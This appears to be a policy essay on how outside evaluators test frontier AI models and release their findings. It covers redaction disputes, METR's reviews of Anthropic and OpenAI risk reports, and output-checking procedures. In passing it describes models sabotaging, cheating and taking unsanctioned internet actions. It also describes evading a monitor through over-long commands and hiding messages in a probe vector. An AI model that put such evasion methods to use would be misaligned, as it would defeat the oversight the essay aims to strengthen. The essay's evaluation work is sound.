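There are good reasons to keep test questions secret, but far fewer to keep the whole testing framework secret. Outsiders who can't see the framework can't judge what a pass means. If a government had published a single time-horizon figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, readers could not have known how much it depended on how cheating was treated. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warns against accepting AI's high-stakes outputs "entirely on the basis of institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence", and the same warning applies to secret tests of AI.

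Secrecy can also keep results from other governments. Signatories to the Code give the AI Office a report on each model's risks, without redactions "unless they are required by national security laws". If the United States classified a test result, the developer might have to remove it from the report. Governments are most likely to classify the results that reveal the greatest danger, so the AI Office might not receive the information it most needs.

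### When the only copy is abroad

Suppose an American developer keeps the only copy of a model at an air-gapped site in Texas and plans to sell the model in Europe. The European Commission orders access for its experts. The US government refuses to let them in because it fears espionage and sees the inspection as an intrusion on its sovereignty.

The developer would then have to break either the European order or the American one. The Code makes an exception for national security law in the developer's written reports, but Article 92 makes none for access to the model. The Commission could fine the developer or block the sale, but it would still not know whether the model was dangerous. Blocking the sale would protect Europeans from some of the risks, but not from a model that broke into their networks from an American data centre.

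The developer could bring a copy of the model to an isolated site in Europe, much as Huawei brought its source code to Banbury, so that European inspectors could work on their own territory. But Huawei was already selling the equipment that ran its code, while this model would be unreleased, and any thief with enough computing power could run a stolen copy. The US government might well forbid the export.

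The Commission could instead send a test to an enclave in Texas. No European official would have to enter the site, and the weights would stay there. But the company being tested would physically control the enclave, under another government's laws. An encrypted test might also alarm the US government, which could not see what the Europeans were asking.

The Commission could also appoint American experts whom the US government would admit. The implementing regulation's rules on appointing experts do not mention nationality. The experts would have to keep the provider's secrets while giving the Commission the relevant information. If the US government classified what they found, they might be unable to report it, so the Commission would need a written agreement on this with the US government before the visit.

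### Relying on the host state's tests

The simplest solution would be for other countries to rely on tests run by the state that hosts the model. This would avoid extra copies of the weights and repeated security checks. Developers could also give one government several weeks with a model instead of three governments a few days each. The host state has a strong interest in preventing a disaster on its own territory, and it can pass laws that bind the site.

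The UK and US AI safety institutes signed a memorandum of understanding and had begun joint testing by 2024. Until there is an international regulator, Tlaie and Farrell suggest that national authorities accredit outside evaluators and that countries support this with bilateral or wider agreements.

However, a host government may not want to share everything it finds. One stated purpose of CAISI's agreements is to help the government understand "the state of international AI competition". If CAISI found that an American model could break into foreign networks, US intelligence agencies might want to use that ability and keep it secret. Publishing the result could also hurt the developer's sales.

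Politics could also affect the tests. According to Tom's Hardware, CAISI lost a director, Collin Burns, after four days. White House officials had reportedly worried about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. A foreign government would have reason to ask whether CAISI treats every developer alike, though this does not show that anyone interfered with a test.

The host may also test for different risks. Tom's Hardware describes CAISI's main subjects as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The Code also requires signatories to assess harmful manipulation and loss of human control over a model, and the Commission might learn little about those two risks from CAISI's results even if it trusted them all.

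A simple calculation shows why a second test can be worthwhile even if it is much weaker. Suppose the host's test has an 80% chance of finding a particular danger, and the host tells its allies about three-quarters of what it finds. An ally then has a 60% chance of learning about the danger. If the ally's own test, with less time and access, has a 50% chance of finding it, and success in one test is independent of the other, the ally's chance of learning about it becomes:

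1 − (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.8

The second test cuts the chance that the ally remains unaware from 40% to 20%. It would help less if both governments used the same methods, because they would tend to miss the same dangers. An ally with limited access should therefore use it to investigate its own questions and risks that the host does not cover.

There is a good case for relying on the host if it shares its methods and detailed results, but a poor one if it shares only a verdict. A reasonable compromise would be for the host to run most of the tests, with a few security-cleared people from an allied institute working alongside its staff. They could see how thorough the tests were and add some of their own, without needing another copy of the weights. UK AISI is well placed to do this because it already works with CAISI. The Commission would find it harder to be invited, because a developer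 would know that anything the Commission's staff saw might lead to a fine.

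## Reviewing and releasing evaluators' findings

A release review checks an evaluator's notes, data or report before they may leave the secure setting, so whoever runs it decides how much the public gains from the evaluator's access. If an evaluator has full access but can't publish anything, only the developer learns of the findings. The developer may fix the faults, but nobody outside, including regulators and customers, can tell whether it did.

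An air gap gives the developer more power over the review of evaluators' findings. When METR tests a model through an API, the model's answers are already on METR's own computers, and only a contract stops METR from publishing them. A court or regulator with the right powers could still demand them. Evaluators at an isolated site can't take any results with them until the developer approves, and if it refuses, they have only what they remember.

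### Secrets, danger and embarrassment

Developers have two good reasons to withhold part of a report. It could reveal trade secrets that a competitor could use, such as the mix of training data, or it could include details that would help someone do harm, such as a working cyberattack. A developer may also want to remove a passage because it makes the company look bad. That is not a good reason, so the developer would probably claim that the passage is secret or dangerous.

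A single passage can raise all three concerns. Suppose evaluators find that a developer's monitor ignores any command longer than a certain length, and that nobody noticed for six months. The exact length would help an attacker, the monitor's design is a trade secret, and the delay in noticing the flaw is embarrassing. A fair review would remove the length and perhaps the design, but leave in the delay.

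A useful test is whether the developer would withhold the same detail if it were favourable. A company that publishes its monitor's detection rate when it is high cannot plausibly call a low rate a trade secret.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports give an unusually clear public view of redaction, because METR read the full text and then commented on what Anthropic had removed. The first was the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions the models take on their own that contribute to a later catastrophe.

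The unredacted version described how Anthropic filtered its training data and trained its models, how the models differed between generations, and how far some internal research had progressed. Anthropic removed small parts of this material and marked each redaction. METR considered what the redactions covered, whether Anthropic's reasons for them were sound, whether the redactions balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements with the report.

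METR found the redactions justified on balance, but some covered evidence that mattered to its judgement, including an estimate of how much Anthropic had scaled up the computing behind Opus 4. METR asked Anthropic to summarise the missing evidence. The final report told readers that METR had received the estimate, but the report did not give the figure.

METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions. One was that training had not penalised the model for writing down thoughts about deception or cheating, since a penalty could teach it to hide them. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised its report. METR could not publish Anthropic's answers, but it printed the questions and told readers that training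 had put some pressure on the model's reasoning. It had managed to interview only one employee to check the answers.

The next review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), covered Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic withheld five passages from the public, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR thought that publishing any of the five would have had some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk. It accepted the four intellectual-property labels, but noted that one of those passages was commercially sensitive and contained no intellectual property. It would have changed only the fifth label, to mention operational security as well as public safety. METR also thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside.

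A developer could easily hide embarrassing findings by labeling them "commercially sensitive", since almost any damaging finding could hurt sales. METR had read the removed passage, so it could tell readers that the removal did little harm. Otherwise, readers would have had only Anthropic's label to rely on.

Counting redacted passages understates what the public is missing, because some evidence never appears in the report. Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions privately, and some answers changed METR's assessment. For example, Anthropic told METR that its scan of training tasks for incentives to seek power had failed on 4% of them, and that a basic human review had found those tasks no more worrying than the rest. METR then downgraded its concern from significant to minor.

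Anthropic also admitted methodological problems in its tests of whether the model could carry out a hidden task unnoticed, and said the model was probably less capable than reported. METR became slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried about undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments. METR was able to publish both points, but it did not assess whether Anthropic should have put each private answer in the report.

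### A conclusion the evidence did not support

The next review, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. A key survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer available was "less than 50%", so someone who thought it 49% likely and someone who thought it impossible would have given the same answer.

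Five employees had at first given other answers. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and Anthropic had counted that person as a no.

METR criticised Anthropic's argument but still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 had automated a field of research.

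Anthropic was expected to correct the survey result. If METR had reviewed only the corrected report, readers might never have learned of the error, so METR published reviews of both the original and the expected correction and recommended the review of the original. METR (2026) had done the same with the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, where the later review dropped two significant and six minor issues after Anthropic revised the report. Other evaluators should copy this practice because it lets developers fix mistakes without removing them from the record.

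Anthropic had a general right to veto publication of both 2026 reviews but did not use it, even though one review found its evidence inadequate. METR rephrased one minor point in the sabotage review that revealed too much about how training had changed, and nothing was removed from the other review. This record is reassuring, but METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion about risk both times. A finding that a valuable model was too dangerous to use would have been a harder test of the veto. METR disagreed with Anthropic in November over whether Anthropic's models had crossed a warning threshold, but by then Anthropic had announced that it could not veto METR's findings.

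### From approval to public objection

OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's June post on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI and METR had an informal understanding that the review would check for confidential material and not judge METR's conclusions about safety. METR changed none of its conclusions. But METR (2026) warned that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. The communications team's involvement is a reason for caution because that team ordinarily works to protect the company's reputation.

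In METR's earlier work with OpenAI, such a review led to redactions in METR's GPT-5 report. Sato, who works at METR, wrote that these covered details of an assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report, and that none affected METR's conclusions.

At OpenAI's request, METR (2025) made one material edit to its review of OpenAI's work on gpt-oss. METR had compared a published paper with an earlier draft, which OpenAI considered confidential, while discussing how OpenAI had followed up one of METR's recommendations. The edit did not change METR's conclusions, but it removed evidence about whether outside advice had made a difference, which is one of the main things the public would want to learn from such a review.

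In September 2026, Dario Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cited two people familiar with the private negotiations, who said that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control because they feared that trade secrets would leak. One of the two said that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on.

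Anthropic told Reuters that the description did not fit all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve the full text, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. However, Reuters had seen an existing contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. The companies' statements may be accurate despite this contract, since a company can promise not to interfere with evaluators' conclusions and still define "confidential" broadly enough to cover most of the evidence for them.

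The terms that followed differed between the two companies, and even between evaluators at the same company.

| Arrangement | The developer's power over publication | What evaluators can tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| METR's reviews of Anthropic, early 2026 | General veto; redaction of sensitive information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything |
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June | Approval of the post; legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information | That OpenAI had these powers |
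| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring, October | Only a broad summary is public; OpenAI may redact it | Nothing about the redactions without OpenAI's agreement |
| METR inside Anthropic, October | No veto; narrowly defined redactions | That they disagree with a redaction, without revealing the text |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, November | May request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable; controls on what employees say | How redactions or refused statements limit the conclusions |
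| Transluce at OpenAI, November | No publication of results on internal-only models | Results on released models |

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the October terms at Anthropic. They are the strongest in the table because METR can say publicly that a redaction is unjustified without revealing what it covers. Anthropic would then have to defend the redaction or accept the damage to its reputation. Readers would still have to trust METR, since they could not check the redacted passage.

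OpenAI's monitoring exercise had the weakest rules on disclosure. OpenAI received the full 61-page report, and Reuters reported that METR and Redwood expected more transparency in future evaluations. OpenAI had good reason to keep much of the report private because it described ways around the monitors. But it could have let the evaluators say how many passages it had removed and why, without revealing much to an attacker.

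Apollo's November terms allowed more explanation. Under the terms thezvi quotes, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence behind a conclusion, and Apollo can then explain how the loss affects its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo because of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection", Mother Jones reports. Evaluators therefore need the right to list the requests a developer refused as well as the right to describe redactions. Apollo has said its reports will include questions it could not assess.

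### What employees tell evaluators

Under OpenAI's November terms, Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it in an "attestation" or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to give an attestation, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo would not need an attestation if it found the gap in the monitoring records, but if the records were missing, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. OpenAI told NPR that it has a process for getting company statements on things assessors learn informally.

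The rule has a reasonable purpose, because an employee can be mistaken or describe a plan the company never carried out. But it gives OpenAI control over testimony that might be the only evidence of a fault. It could also expose the employee who spoke. OpenAI approves the employees Apollo may speak to in advance, so a request for an attestation about one monitor might point to only two or three people. Apollo could reduce this risk by looking for written records first and requesting many attestations at once.

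Employees had reason to worry about being identified. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The *Wall Street Journal*, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, reported that the company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said its investigation had confirmed that they mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures. It also said that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm, and that it had fired no one for raising safety concerns. According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI called the misconduct a "breach of trust" but gave no details of what the three had done.

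The researchers dispute this account. Korbak, the technical contact for METR's Hugging Face investigation, wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong or put anything in writing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes he was actually fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni was told that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking and denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

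Outsiders cannot tell which account is right because OpenAI has not published its evidence, though it may have legitimate reasons not to. Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to pull back from METR. That has not happened so far, since OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR on 16 November, though a narrower one than METR wanted. The researchers' warning about a chilling effect is more persuasive. If three people who worked on safety say they don't know which conversation led to their dismissal, their former colleagues will probably say less to the next evaluator, even if the dismissals were justified.

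A developer could reduce this effect by writing rules on what employees may tell evaluators and promising not to punish anyone who follows them. Reuters reported that more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter in September calling for protection from retaliation, independent control of findings, and broad access to AI companies.

### Four files at the door

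Suppose an evaluator finishes a week at an air-gapped site and asks to take out four files. The first is a table of test scores. The second contains twenty transcripts of the model attempting tasks, each 8,000 tokens long, or about 32 kilobytes. The third is a vector of 16,384 numbers read from the model's internals, which works as a probe for signs of cheating. The fourth is a page describing the part of the training that seems to have caused the cheating.

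| File | Size | Who should decide | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score table | 2 KB | The evaluator, in a format agreed beforehand | 1 working day |
| Twenty transcripts | 640 KB | The developer for secrets; government specialists for danger | 5 working days |
| Vector | 33 KB | The developer's technical reviewer | 3 working days |
| Page on the training method | 3 KB | The developer for details; a neutral reviewer if they disagree | 5 working days |

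Someone has to judge what the files contain, because an automated size limit would not be enough. The files total 678 kilobytes, so a limit of one megabyte would let all of them through. A lower limit would stop the transcripts first and the training page almost last, although the page is probably worth the most to a competitor.

The score table should be the easiest to release because scores can show that a model is dangerous without showing anyone how to misuse it. The developer's staff only need to check that the table follows the agreed format and doesn't reveal something like the name of an unannounced model. They should not be able to block its release over bad scores.

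The transcripts need the most reading. At half an hour per transcript, two reviewers would spend 20 hours between them. They should look for working attacks, weapons advice, private data and details of unreleased products. The developer can recognise its own secrets, but specialists at an institute such as UK AISI or CAISI may be better at judging whether a passage on chemistry would help a terrorist. If a transcript reveals an unfixed flaw in someone's software, the reviewers can withhold those lines until the owner fixes it. The evaluator may also want to black out its own test questions to keep them out of training data.

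Redacting parts of a transcript can change its meaning. If the developer removes the model's reasoning and leaves only its actions, readers cannot tell deliberate cheating from a mistake. The evaluator should therefore see the redacted version before release and be able to replace a misleading transcript with a written summary.

Nobody can read the vector and tell what it contains. At one byte a character, 33 kilobytes could hold the 6,000-character training recipe from the reading-room example five times over. Even a genuine probe could carry a hidden message. If the evaluator changed only the last binary digit of each number, the probe would work almost as well, but the file would have room for:

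16,384 bits ÷ 8 = 2,048 bytes

That is about two-thirds of a page of text. The technical reviewer could check for this by rerunning the evaluator's approved code on the same data and comparing the two vectors, allowing for small rounding differences.

Even a genuine probe vector reveals the model's width, and outsiders could not use it without the weights. The evaluator could leave the vector on site and publish its method for building the probe and the probe's accuracy. It could also take a hash of the vector off site, so that a later evaluator could check that the stored copy had not changed.

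The page on the training method is the hardest to review because the same sentences contain both the secret and the finding. If rewarding fast answers taught the model to skip safety checks, the public needs to know about the link, but not the size of the reward or the name of the training technique. The developer could remove those details, but the evaluator should keep the right to publish a sentence such as "A reward used in training encouraged the model to skip safety checks." In 2025, METR similarly told readers that there had been pressure on the model's reasoning but could not publish Anthropic's answers.

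### Output checking in statistical centres

Statistical offices have long dealt with a similar problem. They let approved researchers study confidential records, such as tax returns or hospital stays, inside secure centres. The researchers cannot take the records away, and trained staff check every table or graph before it leaves, a practice called output checking.

Checkers usually apply a few published rules. Each figure in a table must cover a minimum number of people or firms, often around ten. No single firm may account for most of a total, because a rival could then estimate that firm's share. They also compare new results with earlier ones. If one table gives the total wages of 40 people and another gives the total for 39 of them, anyone can subtract to find the remaining person's wage.

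AI developers could borrow several of these methods. Publishing the rules in advance would let evaluators prepare files that are likely to pass. With a list of low-risk formats, reviewers could approve score tables quickly and spend more of their time on transcripts. Many statistical centres let researchers argue for exceptions to the minimum count, and evaluators should be able to do so too.

Reviewers would also need to compare releases, because two together can reveal something that neither reveals alone. For example, a reviewer might approve a vector taken before a stage of training and, a month later, one taken after it. The difference between them would show how that stage had changed the model.

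Statistical offices set a minimum count for released results because rare cases could identify a person. Applying that rule would be a serious mistake in safety testing, where a rare case may be the most important finding. UK AISI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol took unsanctioned actions on the internet in one of its 35 runs, and a minimum of ten cases would have removed that result.

Averaging over 1,000 patients hides each patient's record, but combining cases does not protect a training recipe, because the recipe is a single secret that one sentence can reveal. People who check statistics before release also seldom have to judge whether a table would teach someone to make a weapon.

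The greatest difference is who does the checking. A statistical office protects the people in its records and usually has little stake in a study's conclusions, whereas a developer that checks an evaluator's report is judging criticism of itself. Copying the rules without an impartial checker would leave out much of what makes the practice trustworthy.

### A neutral reviewer

A neutral reviewer could settle disputes over redactions. METR has considered sharing sensitive information through government bodies or trusted intermediaries, according to Pulse Augur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, a summary of an early METR proposal. The reviewer would need technical knowledge and security clearance, and neither the developer nor the evaluator should be able to dismiss the reviewer without the other's agreement. At an air-gapped site, the reviewer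 would have to work inside, which would add one more person who could leak information.

The reviewer could settle some disputes in a day. For example, Anthropic withheld five passages from the Opus 4.6 report, and METR thought part of one could have been published. Reviewing METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic's research speed would have been much more work.

A developer is unlikely to give an outside reviewer the power to publish its trade secrets. It might more readily accept a reviewer who could only report the outcome, for example that 12 of 14 redactions were justified. The two unjustified redactions would stay in place unless the developer agreed to remove them, but readers would know about them. This arrangement is weaker than a power to order publication, but it would be easier to set up voluntarily and could not leak a secret. If a law required outside evaluations, it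 could also give the reviewer the power to order publication.

### Deadlines and appeals

The main choice in setting a review deadline is what happens if the developer doesn't respond. At present, the findings usually stay unpublished. The post *Total research transparency would be nice*, whose author had just run a long risk assessment involving several AI companies, complains that evaluators have "to justify in advance why every scrap of information" they publish is relevant to misalignment. A better rule would require the developer to justify each redaction and let the evaluator publish if the developer missed the deadline.

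That rule suits score tables and written conclusions. It is too risky for transcripts that might contain weapons advice, because publication cannot be undone. If the deadline passes for such a transcript, a government specialist should decide whether to release it, and the evaluator could publish its general conclusion in the meantime.

An evaluator's report can still be late even if the developer approves it quickly. METR began reviewing the Opus 4.6 sabotage report on 11 February 2026, sent its review to Anthropic for approval on 4 March, and posted it on 12 March. Approval therefore took at most eight of the 29 days. By then the public had been using the model for weeks, so a review has to start earlier to influence a release decision.

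An appeal would add to the delay. If an evaluation takes 20 working days, the release review takes five and an appeal takes ten, the public waits seven weeks for the findings. A developer could exploit the delay by contesting every passage. The evaluator should therefore be able to publish the undisputed parts immediately, with the disputed passages marked, and the neutral reviewer should publish how many of the developer's objections failed.

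The people who decide whether to release or stop a model should not have to wait for the public version of an evaluator's findings. OpenAI's arrangement with Transluce, which sends unredacted findings to a board committee, is a useful start. A developer could also send the full report to a regulator on the day the evaluator finishes it. The evaluator could keep a hash of the full report so that, if a dispute reached court years later, the court could confirm that nobody had altered it.

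These procedures can deal only with what evaluators put in their drafts. Reuters reported that after the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood changed their report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed. But they acknowledged that they drafted and edited the report with an eye to the risk of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". A neutral reviewer cannot restore a criticism that an evaluator softened before anyone else saw it. A legal right of access would reduce the pressure to soften criticism, because the developer could not withdraw access after a harsh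 report.
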